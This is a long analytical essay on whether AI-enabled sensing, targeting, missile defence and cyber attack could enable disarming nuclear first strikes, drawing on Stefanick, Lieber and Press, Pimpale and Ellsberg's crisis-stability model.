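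### How many sensors would an ocean need?

Suppose a navy wants to listen to 10 million square km of ocean, and each of its sensors can hear a submarine up to 10 km away. Each sensor covers a circle:

π × 10² ≈ 314 square km

10,000,000 ÷ 314 ≈ 32,000 sensors

Circles must overlap to cover an area completely, so leaving no gaps would take about 38,500 sensors. Doubling each sensor's range would cut either number to a quarter, so even a modest improvement in software would be valuable. But even 8,000 sensors would be a huge network to build, power and repair at sea, and US missile submarines can operate in an area several times this size.

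A range of 10 km falls between the best and worst cases. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how far away US equipment could detect Chinese submarines by sound near the Miyako Strait, between two of Japan's southern islands. A long array on the seabed could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km, depending on the conditions and the method. An array towed behind a ship could detect it at only 1 to 6 km. If the same submarine moved at high speed, the towed array might detect it at up to 49 km, so missile submarines on patrol move slowly.

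A navy could instead send attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, to search the area. Stefanick works through a case in which ten of them look for five missile submarines in 3 million square km, roughly the size of the Russian or the Chinese patrol areas. The searchers move at 10 km/h, detect everything within 10 km, and know in advance which fifth of the area each target is in. They would need 63 days to find all five if the targets stayed still. Moving targets can enter water that the searchers have already checked, so it would take about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any given one. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five would be only about 10%. The calculation favours the searchers because it leaves out false alarms, decoys and attacks on the searchers.

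### Magnetic sensors

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect this with a magnetometer. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. Coy (2025) points out in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* that a sensor ten times more sensitive would therefore detect a submarine only slightly more than twice as far away.

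The maker of a current naval magnetometer gives its range as 1.2 km. Coy's thesis puts the upper limit at about 10 km, for a sensor as sensitive as those hospitals use to record the brain's magnetic fields. That limit ignores magnetic noise from the surroundings. In one test of an airborne sensor, enough noise remained after processing that Coy's formula would give a range of less than 3 km. AI could help remove more noise, but reaching the 10 km limit would require removing about 99% of what was left. Even with that range, covering the world's oceans would take about a million floating sensors.

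National Security Journal reports a Chinese claim that a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone could track US missile submarines. Such a sensor might well help an aircraft confirm a submarine's position after sonar had found it, but a more sensitive instrument cannot change how quickly the submarine's magnetic signal weakens with distance.

### Radar and lasers

Radar can't detect a submerged submarine directly, but it might detect its wake. Some of the water disturbed by a moving submarine can reach the surface and alter the pattern of small waves. Synthetic-aperture radar can sometimes detect these changes from orbit. The signal is strongest when the submarine is fast and shallow, and extremely weak when it is slow and deep. Strong winds and the wakes of surface ships make the signal even harder to detect.

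AI could learn to recognise fainter wakes, but it would need many examples of real submarines at known depths and speeds, and mainly the navies that operate the submarines have that data. A program that reported every faint pattern would also produce too many false tracks to follow. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably find a slow, deep missile submarine. Quantum radar is unlikely to change this. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the think tank CSIS, advises scepticism about claims that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer", because its range is limited and it is sensitive to noise.

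Laser sensing, or lidar, sends pulses of light into the water and times the reflections. A submarine reflects the light sooner than the deep water around it would. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, this works down to about 200 metres, and China is developing a system meant to reach 500. But clouds and sea ice block the light, and cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50% and 80%.

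Lasers also cover the ocean slowly. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts, firing about 2,000 pulses a second, to hit a submarine three times in one pass. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres wide, one satellite would take about four and a half years to cover 10 million square km. A wider beam would cover more water but spread the same energy more thinly. AI could tell a submarine's reflection from a whale's more often, but it could not detect a submarine if no light returned from it.

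### Underwater drones

Drones could carry sensors close to a submarine, where the signals are stronger, but their main difficulty is energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power source that could travel for about 12 days at 9.3 km/h, covering about 2,780 km, or for about 30 hours at 19 km/h, covering only 560 km. A missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines would give a drone more range, but the submarine could hear them.

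Each drone could hand over to another before its power ran out, but replacements would have to wait everywhere the submarine might go. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 km, and finds that a relay across 10 million square km would need about 100,000 of them. That assumption is generous, because the submarine would probably hear a signal loud enough to carry 10 km.

AI can improve a drone's steering, its choice of where to search and its ability to avoid nets, reefs and decoys. Stefanick expects this autonomy to mature slowly, which seems the most likely of his forecasts to prove too cautious. But better software would not give a drone more energy. Pimpale suggests fitting drones with small nuclear reactors. Stefanick argues that such a drone would also need all the quieting features of a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much as one.

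### Why protection may improve faster

Stefanick, who has researched undersea warfare since 1985, argues that for at least the next 20 years new technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", areas near their own coasts that their ships, aircraft and attack submarines defend. There they can lay sensors on the seabed, connect them to the shore by cable and repair them easily. They can also use active sonar freely because they do not need to hide their sensors, while a US submarine in the same waters has to stay silent.

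The longer an attack submarine searches a bastion, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors. If those sensors would find the intruder at three times the rate that it would find the missile submarine, the intruder has a 75% chance of being found first. The defender can improve these odds by adding sensors. If an intruder is already following a missile submarine, the missile submarine can lead it past a sensor, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

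Defenders can also use decoys. Russia has been developing Surrogat, a drone with an advertised range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine's sound. A simple decoy needs little more than a recording and an underwater loudspeaker. Generative AI could produce more varied sounds, but Stefanick expects this to improve existing decoys rather than transform them.

AI for detection may also work better for the defender. The defender's fixed sensors can record local noise all year, and it knows when its own vessels passed by, which gives it labelled training examples. A visiting submarine has neither advantage. Published tests show that neural networks still perform worse when the signal is faint compared with the noise, and the best systems combine them with a physical model of how sound travels through the ocean.

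Much of this argument concerns coastal waters. US missile submarines patrol the open ocean, mostly without escorts, and avoid detection by being very quiet and having a large area to hide in. Defensive sensors matter less for them, but an attacker would need a far larger sensor network to find them.

### The case for large networks

Other researchers expect the advantage to shift to the searcher. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University judged it likely in most circumstances that science and technology would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, according to *See-through seas*. The same article quotes a US review of nuclear policy that found no credible near-term threat to the country's missile submarines. The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods, but a submarine that is safe now could still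 be in service in the 2050s.

David Stupples expects change much sooner. In an article published by City St George's, University of London, he argues that AI could make submarine hunting predictive rather than reactive, much as meteorology moved from observing the weather to forecasting it, and that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s. China is already building a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, according to Graham and Singer in *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*.

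Pimpale gives a fuller technical case, as part of a wider argument that AI could make military research and production much cheaper. Pimpale accepts that no single sensor would be enough and that better sonar alone would leave submarines with the advantage, and so proposes combining sonar, magnetometers, drones, and satellites carrying radar or lasers. A satellite might detect a possible wake and direct a drone to listen nearby. Because much of the work is software, a country with a large lead in AI might build a useful network in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, even with AI doing most of the design. The attacker could also wait for clear skies.

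As with launchers, checking one sensor's reports against another's removes many false alarms if their errors are independent. But if each of two sensors detects a slow, deep submarine only 10% of the time, both will detect it only 1% of the time. Software can do better by combining the sensors' raw data rather than their separate detections. That requires sending large amounts of data, which is easy for satellites and for sensors on cables but very hard for drones underwater.

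The disagreement depends largely on whether one country could get far ahead in AI. Stefanick assumes that the United States, Russia and China will improve at about the same pace, and that each will anticipate a large network and prepare jammers and decoys. Pimpale assumes a wide gap, and suggests that a country might hide its preparations, such as by secretly adding a radar role to communication satellites. A wide enough gap would make Pimpale's timetable more plausible for the software and satellites. The timetable remains weak for the equipment at sea, because a country would still have to manufacture, place and maintain thousands of devices there, and Pimpale names mass production as the biggest uncertainty. Another hope, detecting neutrinos from a submarine's reactor with a compact device, relies on an effect that may not be physically possible.

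### When the United States could follow Soviet submarines

Missile submarines have been tracked at sea before. In the 1960s and 1970s, the missiles on Soviet submarines had a short range, so the submarines had to cross the Atlantic to threaten most US cities. Many passed between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where the United States had laid hydrophones on the seabed. In deep water, sound bends back towards the depth at which it travels slowest and can follow that layer for hundreds of kilometres. The hydrophones gave a submarine's rough position, and the US Navy sent aircraft and attack submarines to locate it precisely.

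By the 1980s, Soviet missiles had enough range that the submarines carrying them could stay in bastions near home. The United States responded with hydrophone arrays towed behind ships and with intelligence, including taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said that if Soviet missile submarines were at sea, a US attack submarine was following them.

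The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that US intelligence had been much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most scholars of deterrence had assumed. Their work gives strong reason not to treat submarines as permanently safe. It also shows that outsiders, and perhaps the country whose submarines are at risk, may not learn of such an advantage until long afterwards.

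But the US advantage depended on conditions that have since changed. Soviet submarines were noisy, but later classes were much quieter. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need many of those 50 for other work. Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain such a large acoustic advantage over Russia or China.

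### Whose submarines are most exposed?

Of the three largest nuclear powers, China probably has the most exposed submarines. The US Office of Naval Intelligence estimated in 2009 that China's Jin-class missile submarines were easier to detect than Russia's Cold War-era Akula-class attack submarines. Chinese sources say later versions of the Jin class are quieter. *Exposed Undersea* (Martinson, 2025) examines how Chinese naval officers view the problem.

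A modest gain from AI would matter most in narrow passages, which need far fewer seabed arrays than the thousands required for an open ocean. To reach the Pacific from the East China Sea, for example, a Chinese submarine would usually pass through the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 km wide. If each array could detect a submarine at 50 km, three in a line would cover the strait. At 5 km, it would take 25. China can avoid the strait by keeping its submarines in the South China Sea, and they are not easy to find even there. James Fanell, a retired US naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun. He concluded that the US Navy should follow each one from the moment it left port.

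Russia's newer submarines are quieter, perhaps close to US levels, but they leave from bases that Russia's opponents can watch. Since Finland joined NATO, some of the most sensitive northern bases have been within 200 km of the alliance's territory. India's three submarines may be at least as exposed as China's, though there is little public evidence of how noisy they are.

US, British and French submarines are the hardest to find once they reach deep water. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that even modern sonar may give little warning of another quiet submarine. The United States can have several at sea at once, so an enemy that found one would not have found the rest. The United Kingdom usually has only one on patrol, so an enemy that followed it out of port would have located every British warhead at sea.

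## If the weapons could be found, would a disarming first strike work?

An attacker who had found an opponent's weapons would still have to destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. Missile defence and attacks on command networks, the two other routes that Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed on 80,000 Hours, might stop any that survived. None of the three methods looks sufficient by itself against the United States, Russia or China, but an attacker could combine them, and success with one makes the others easier. For example, a missile defence that 300 missiles would overwhelm might be able to stop five that survived a first strike.

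### What accuracy has done to silos

Lieber and Press (2017) make the main case that disarming strikes have become more feasible, in *The New Era of Counterforce*. Their evidence is clearest on silos, where success depends on how close a warhead lands. Press (2023) gives the distances in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*. In the mid-1980s, the most advanced US ballistic missile had a median miss distance of 183 metres, meaning that half its warheads landed closer than that. By 2010 the average for US missiles was 90 to 120 metres. Newer fuzes, which set off a warhead above the silo if it is about to fly past, have since had roughly the same effect as cutting the distance to 60 metres.

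Engineers call the median miss distance the circular error probable, or CEP. The textbook formula for the chance that one warhead destroys its target, the single-shot kill probability, is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the target. If R is 180 metres and the CEP is also 180 metres, P is 50%. With the same R and a CEP of 90 metres, R ÷ CEP is 2, and P is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. With a CEP of 60 metres, P is 99.8%.

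Better accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. A warhead's lethal radius grows with the cube root of its explosive yield, so if the CEP is halved, a warhead with an eighth of the yield is as likely to destroy its target. Press counts the improvement since 1985 as two halvings, which would allow one sixty-fourth of the yield. The fall from 183 metres to 60 given above would allow about one twenty-eighth. Either reduction would greatly lower deaths from fallout, especially if the warhead exploded in the air.

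The formula leaves out missiles that break down. If one in ten does, a warhead with a 94% kill probability has only an 84% chance of destroying the silo. Two warheads from different missiles would raise that to about 98%. A third would raise it further, but planners used to avoid sending one because of "fratricide", in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next. Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has largely removed this problem. A warhead that arrives now almost always destroys the silo, so a silo usually survives only if the first missile failed in flight, and then there was no explosion to disrupt the next warhead.

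The Belfer Center summary of Lieber and Press's work puts the modelled chance that a US submarine-launched warhead destroys a hardened silo at about 9% in 1985 and 90% in 2017. It concludes that a plausible strike could eliminate 200 silos. Press gives a rise from 79% to 96% for two warheads from land-based Minuteman III missiles. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press recall that their 2006 model tested a US strike on Russia's whole arsenal, which they chose as the hardest case, and suggested that the strike could succeed.

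These models apply only to missiles that stay in their silos, and an attacker could not know in advance whether Russia would launch its missiles on warning. The numbers also apply mainly to attacks with nuclear warheads. In 2016 Lieber and Press still saw a sizeable gap between nuclear and conventional weapons, because the most powerful conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT and the smallest US nuclear weapon with the force of about 300 tons. By 2023 Press expected that conventional weapons would soon be able to carry out most of a disarming strike.

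### The dispute over submarines

In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for doubting the survivability of US missile submarines. Lieber and Press had pointed out that Soviet submarines were tracked during the Cold War, with much help from better listening equipment and data processing, and they expected further advances to help submarine hunters again. Snyder and Pelopidas thought this argument assumed its conclusion and ignored physical limits. They held that any serious assessment has to start by estimating the greatest distance at which a searcher could hear a US submarine, which Lieber and Press had not done.

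Snyder and Pelopidas cite a 1980s estimate that an Ohio-class submarine, the type the United States still operates, has a source level of 90 to 110 decibels. The sonar in the earlier example, which could detect a 120-decibel submarine at 1,000 metres, would detect a 110-decibel submarine at about 320 metres and a 90-decibel one at about 30 metres. A larger array would detect them from farther away.

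In a 2023 chapter, Press argues that sceptics assess one sensor at a time, often an early version, whereas the US Navy used many kinds together to hunt Soviet submarines and practised following them for decades. But the Cold War record does not provide the missing estimate of how far away anyone could hear a US submarine today.

Ludvik (2017), reviewing the original article, similarly noted that secrecy had limited Lieber and Press to showing how vulnerable submarines were in the past, which left their present vulnerability uncertain. Ludvik also pointed out that the analysis of mobile launchers used North Korea's road network and that, as Lieber and Press admitted in a footnote, the results could not be applied directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

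The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Lieber and Press think the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their forces, while weaker countries with small arsenals will struggle. Snyder and Pelopidas were arguing that US submarines can survive, and those are the hardest target for an attacker.

### Why nearly all is not enough

Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each of ten submarines, and each search succeeds or fails independently. The chance of finding all ten is:

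0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The attacker would therefore miss at least one submarine about two times in three. Winter-Levy said a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

The problem gets worse with more targets. This table assumes 200 targets and independent attacks.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion |
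| 95% | 10 | About 1 in 29,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

To have a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each one.

Real failures are often not independent, and this changes the calculation in a way that can mislead a leader. Suppose one detection method either works against all ten submarines or fails against all ten, with a 90% chance that it works. The chance of finding every submarine rises from 35%, the figure for independent failures, to 90%, but there is also a 10% chance of finding none. Similarly, if there were a 5% chance that a hidden fault affected every attacking missile, the average number of silos left would still be ten out of 200, but the actual number would be either zero or 200.

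AI could easily introduce errors of this kind. If one classifier identifies every launcher, a single type of decoy could fool it across the whole country. Adding more warheads or more observations from the same sensor would not help much, since the classifier would still mistake the decoys for launchers.

### No rehearsal

An attacker could not look for shared errors by testing the whole operation because, as Winter-Levy pointed out, a state cannot practise destroying another's submarines, launchers, silos and command posts all at once. It can test its missiles, follow submarines in peacetime and run simulations. But the simulations would include only the countermeasures it already knew about, and the parts of the operation would have to work together for the first time in the real attack.

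More capable AI might improve simulations without removing this doubt. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had not been fooled by any decoy, and then risk the country on that belief by launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Ludvik notes that later crises in which a great power considered striking a small nuclear arsenal also ended without such an attack.

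Critics of damage limitation argue that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States, and they are right that this makes a peacetime strike irrational. Their argument is less reassuring in a war, because a leader who already expected a nuclear attack would compare an imperfect strike with that attack rather than with peace.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

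According to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*, the United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles. Pimpale puts the chance that an interceptor hits its target at 55%. If the United States fired four interceptors at each missile, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping that missile, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles.

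The defender could do better with "shoot-look-shoot", which means firing one interceptor, checking whether it hit, and firing again only if it missed. With the same 55% success rate and up to four attempts, this would use an average of 1.7 interceptors per missile, so 44 interceptors would be enough for about 25 missiles. The method needs time between shots, which Press says more sensitive radars provide by detecting missiles further away. He thinks defences may now be able to "mop up" the few weapons that survive a first strike.

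Decoys are a serious obstacle to missile defense. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels alongside the heavy warhead, and several interceptors might chase the same balloon. AI could help distinguish the two by small differences in their movement, heat or radar signals. But the side launching the missiles controls what its decoys look like, and Winter-Levy said it could alter its missile tests to corrupt the data the AI learns from.

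In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against all kinds of missile attack. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Most of the money would pay for interceptors in orbit, which would try to hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. A missile is bright and slow at that stage and has not yet released its decoys.

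Orbital interceptors have to fly low to reach a missile in time, and most are on the wrong side of the planet at any moment. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that engaging just ten missiles launched almost simultaneously would take 7,800 satellites. At $22 million each, one set would cost about $172 billion, and atmospheric drag would bring the satellites down within about five years. The CBO concluded that even the full system could not "fully counter a large attack" from Russia or China.

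The Pentagon's actual plan is narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise strike on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that companies are competing to build orbital interceptors, with flight tests beginning in 2027, and that Congress is unlikely to approve the extra $18 billion Trump requested for the coming year. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that Guetlein has told lawmakers these interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable.

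The first stage would mainly protect the United States' own ability to retaliate, so it is hard to call it a threat to anyone's second strike. Russia and China have more reason to worry about the second stage. A shield that could stop only 10 or 20 missiles would be useless against a full attack by either country, but it might matter a great deal if a first strike had already destroyed most of that country's weapons.

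Missile defence also cannot stop weapons that are not missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of thousands of miles, and a desperate state might try to smuggle a nuclear device into a port.

### Could AI reverse the costs?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive to be practical, but that AI could change this. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering an extra weapon with the cost of building it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building interceptors will be outspent. But if AI lets that country make interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still spends $1 million per missile, the ratio shifts in favor of the country building interceptors.

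In that example, costs have to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale's main forecast is that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and sales and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated all of this office and engineering work, costs would fall two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on building and launching their products by roughly 70% to 80%. Some of that is possible, because suppliers' prices include engineering work too. Pimpale notes that a device satellites use to determine their orientation can cost over $100,000, although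 its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the companies and their suppliers would still have to pay for materials, welding, assembly and testing.

Pimpale's plan would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and whether it is affordable depends on the size of the saving. This table uses the CBO's price and a five-year service life.

| Price per satellite | First 100,000 | Replacements each year |
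|---|---|---|
| $22 million | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion |
| $7.3 million (threefold cut) | $730 billion | $150 billion |
| $2.2 million (tenfold cut) | $220 billion | $44 billion |

A superpower could afford the last of these prices, and might afford the second at great sacrifice. *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that interceptors account for most of the expense. This supports Pimpale's case, because cheaper engineering might lower the total enough, while cheaper launches would not.

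A first strike would sharply reduce the defender's cost advantage in building more missiles. On the CBO's figures, each extra missile launched at the same moment requires the attacker to have another 780 satellites, which would cost about $1.7 billion even after a tenfold cut. A missile costs about $50 million. But if a first strike destroys 95% of the defender's missiles, the defender must build 20 more, at a cost of $1 billion, to gain about one more survivor. This effect is the most worrying part of Pimpale's argument, though it works only if the attacker can already find and hit almost everything.

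Production would be another limit. Replacing a fifth of 100,000 satellites each year means building about 55 a day, and every design would need flight tests. Pimpale accepts that smarter AI would eventually stop speeding up the work, because people could not run experiments fast enough. Pimpale's timetable for software may be too cautious, though. In the longer essay, Pimpale expected AI to handle multi-day tasks independently by the early 2030s, but AI agents already often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

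The attacker would also have to keep a sufficient lead in AI for long enough to turn it into a disarming capability. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years, but puts the current US lead over China at about seven months. Pimpale expects the gap to widen as secrecy tightens and AI helps to build better AI. That could happen, but the rest of the plan depends on this forecast, and the leading country would have to protect its secrets throughout.

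Meanwhile, the other side would be responding. *The Limits of Damage Limitation* (2017), an exchange about US nuclear strategy towards China, cites the physicist Herbert York's term "the fallacy of the last move" for the mistake of assuming that an opponent will not respond to one's latest improvement. Pimpale avoids the simple version of this mistake by arguing that the country with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster. That is plausible for satellites and software, but many countermeasures, such as netting, tunnels and decoys, need little advanced technology. A rival would also see tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit long before they were all in place.

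### Attacking the command networks

Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten an opponent's NC3, and also the hardest to assess. Better software would not help against some other parts of NC3. Certain command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and an attacker may be unable to destroy them even if it knows exactly where they are.

Pimpale notes that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, can already find flaws in computer systems. That does not show that AI could break into a military command system, and Winter-Levy said that NC3 systems are probably among a state's best-protected networks. But it does give governments good reason to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, as Lalwani recommends.

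States send orders over several separate systems that use different frequencies and software, and some parts may not be digital. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) notes that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network, so an attacker cannot hack them directly but might interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses.

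An attacker would need to keep its access to the defender's network hidden, possibly for years, until the attack. A routine software update could remove that access without the attacker realising. If the defender discovered the intrusion in a crisis, it might conclude that a first strike was about to begin. Testing the attacker's methods on the real network would carry the same risk.

A cyber attack would probably do more to delay retaliation than to prevent it. Pimpale also thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but suggests that AI could find flaws that let an attacker confuse operators, slow them down or make them doubt their instruments. Even a short delay might give other weapons time to reach their targets. The benefit is less certain against submarines, because some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry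 a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

### If progress is very fast

Goldstein and Salib ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would end nuclear deterrence. They discuss the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligent AI could find an opponent's weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They are unsure whether this would work, because nuclear weapons rely on old and fairly simple technology, and even superintelligent AI could not make a submarine's faint engine noise travel further through churning water. They warn against both underestimating AI and assuming that it can do anything.

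Winter-Levy and Lalwani are somewhat more confident that deterrence will survive. They expect the contest between hiding weapons and finding them to continue, and an attacker would still have to succeed almost everywhere on the first attempt. But they think countries may adapt at different speeds, and that a state could become vulnerable for a time if AI advanced faster than the state could respond. Lalwani said that if AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, that "could really change the calculus" on deterrence.

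Governments would still need time to test such a system, change their plans and persuade leaders to trust it. Winter-Levy thinks these delays would outlast many of the technical ones, though no one can say by how much. This case is harder to dismiss because a rival might not see the breakthrough coming. It could see a new radar fleet or a field of seabed sensors, but not better software for analysing data that a country already collects. But an attacker that relied on such a breakthrough would not have had time to build the interceptors it needed for any missiles the software missed.

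## What do states do if they believe their weapons can be found?

An attacker would have to be almost certain of finding an opponent's weapons before risking a disarming first strike, but the opponent needs much less evidence to start worrying. If its leaders think a rival might be able to find their launchers or submarines, they have reason to build more weapons, put them on higher alert or relax the controls on them. This is true even if the rival's tracking system would fail in a war, because the leaders cannot inspect the system and the rival keeps its limits secret.

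### When striking first looks better

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, worked out how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before a leader preferred to strike first, and called this level the "critical risk". Ellsberg was then an economist at RAND, and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. A simplified version of the condition uses three quantities:

- **p:** the chance, in the leader's judgement, that the enemy will attack.
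- **Lw:** the loss from waiting and being hit.
- **Lf:** the loss from striking first, mainly from enemy weapons that survive and retaliate.

Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes, so the expected loss from waiting is p × Lw. Striking first costs Lf whatever the enemy was planning. Striking first therefore looks better when p × Lw is greater than Lf, which means:

p > Lf ÷ Lw

Suppose Lw is 100. If the leader expects losses of 80 from retaliation, Lf is 80 and the threshold is 0.8, so an enemy attack would have to seem more than 80% likely before the leader would strike first. If the leader comes to believe, because of a new tracking system, that few enemy weapons would survive a first strike, Lf might fall to 30 and the threshold to 0.3.

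The decision to strike depends on what the leader believes. Suppose the tracking system does not work and the true Lf is still 80. A leader who thinks an attack is 50% likely would strike, expecting to lose 30 by striking instead of 50 by waiting, but would actually lose 80.

The country whose weapons seem exposed makes the same calculation. Its leaders know that the rival now has less to lose by attacking, so they raise their own estimate of p. The rival can foresee this and may begin to fear an attack too. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined how such fears could build on each other through a "multiplier" effect. Ellsberg thought the effect would matter most when both sides had low thresholds.

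The threshold can also fall when a leader expects to lose a conventional war, because waiting then brings a loss, Lp, even if no nuclear attack comes. The threshold becomes (Lf − Lp) ÷ (Lw − Lp). With Lf at 30, Lw at 100 and Lp at 20, it drops from 0.3 to about 0.13.

The model gives a leader only two choices, but a real leader could also move weapons to safety, negotiate or wait an hour for better information. It holds p fixed, although preparing to strike would alarm the enemy and raise p. It also leaves out accidents, unauthorised launches and any reluctance to kill millions of people, unless the leader includes that reluctance in Lf. Nobody can measure p. Ellsberg called the framework "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not expect it to provide answers.

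A new weapon can make the other side more likely to strike. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put US missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to US retaliation. But they would have made a US first strike more damaging, which would have lowered the Soviet threshold for striking first and given Soviet leaders more reason to expect an attack. Submarines have the opposite effect if they replace exposed missiles, because they strengthen retaliation without adding much to a first strike.

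### How an exposed state might respond

Building more weapons is the slowest response and the easiest for others to see. It works if tracking is imperfect, since more weapons will survive an attack on a larger force. Bracken argued in his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that better tracking of mobile missiles causes arms races for this reason. The rival cannot know that the new missiles are meant only for retaliation, and it now has more targets to find, so it may build more sensors and missiles.

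A state can disperse its existing weapons much faster, by sending launchers out of their bases, submarines to sea and bombers to other airfields. Press (2019) warns in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that such steps, along with switching on emergency wartime communications, can look like preparations to attack. AI could make this worse by alerting the rival within minutes that launchers had left their bases, without being able to establish why. The rival would also know that its chance of destroying the launchers was falling with each hour.

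Launch on warning protects missiles without hiding them. In the model, it raises the attacker's Lf and therefore its threshold. But it creates the risk of acting on a false warning, and it alarms the rival, because missiles ready to fire within minutes look the same whether or not their owner plans to strike first.

A state might also give commanders authority in advance to launch if they lose contact with their leaders. Press points out that dispersal helps little without this, since an attack on the leadership could leave the scattered launchers with no orders. But delegating authority increases the number of people who could launch without permission. A rival cannot see who holds launch authority, so the arrangement can deter only if the state announces it, and the rival then has to worry about the judgement of every local commander.

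Automation could let states assess warnings faster, keep uncrewed weapons on patrol for long periods or, at the extreme, retaliate without a human decision. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A rival that sees an uncrewed nuclear submarine therefore has to guess how much the submarine's software can do alone, and may assume the worst in a crisis.

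### China's build-up and Russia's new weapons

China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, when it had about 290 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that more warheads are in production, and the Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources and concludes that the main motive for the buildup was fear that US counterforce and missile defences could prevent China from retaliating.

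The timing suggests that AI was not the original cause. According to Zhang, China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, and set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16. Project Maven began only in 2017. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* notes that China's 2015 defence white paper already gave priority to early warning and rapid response.

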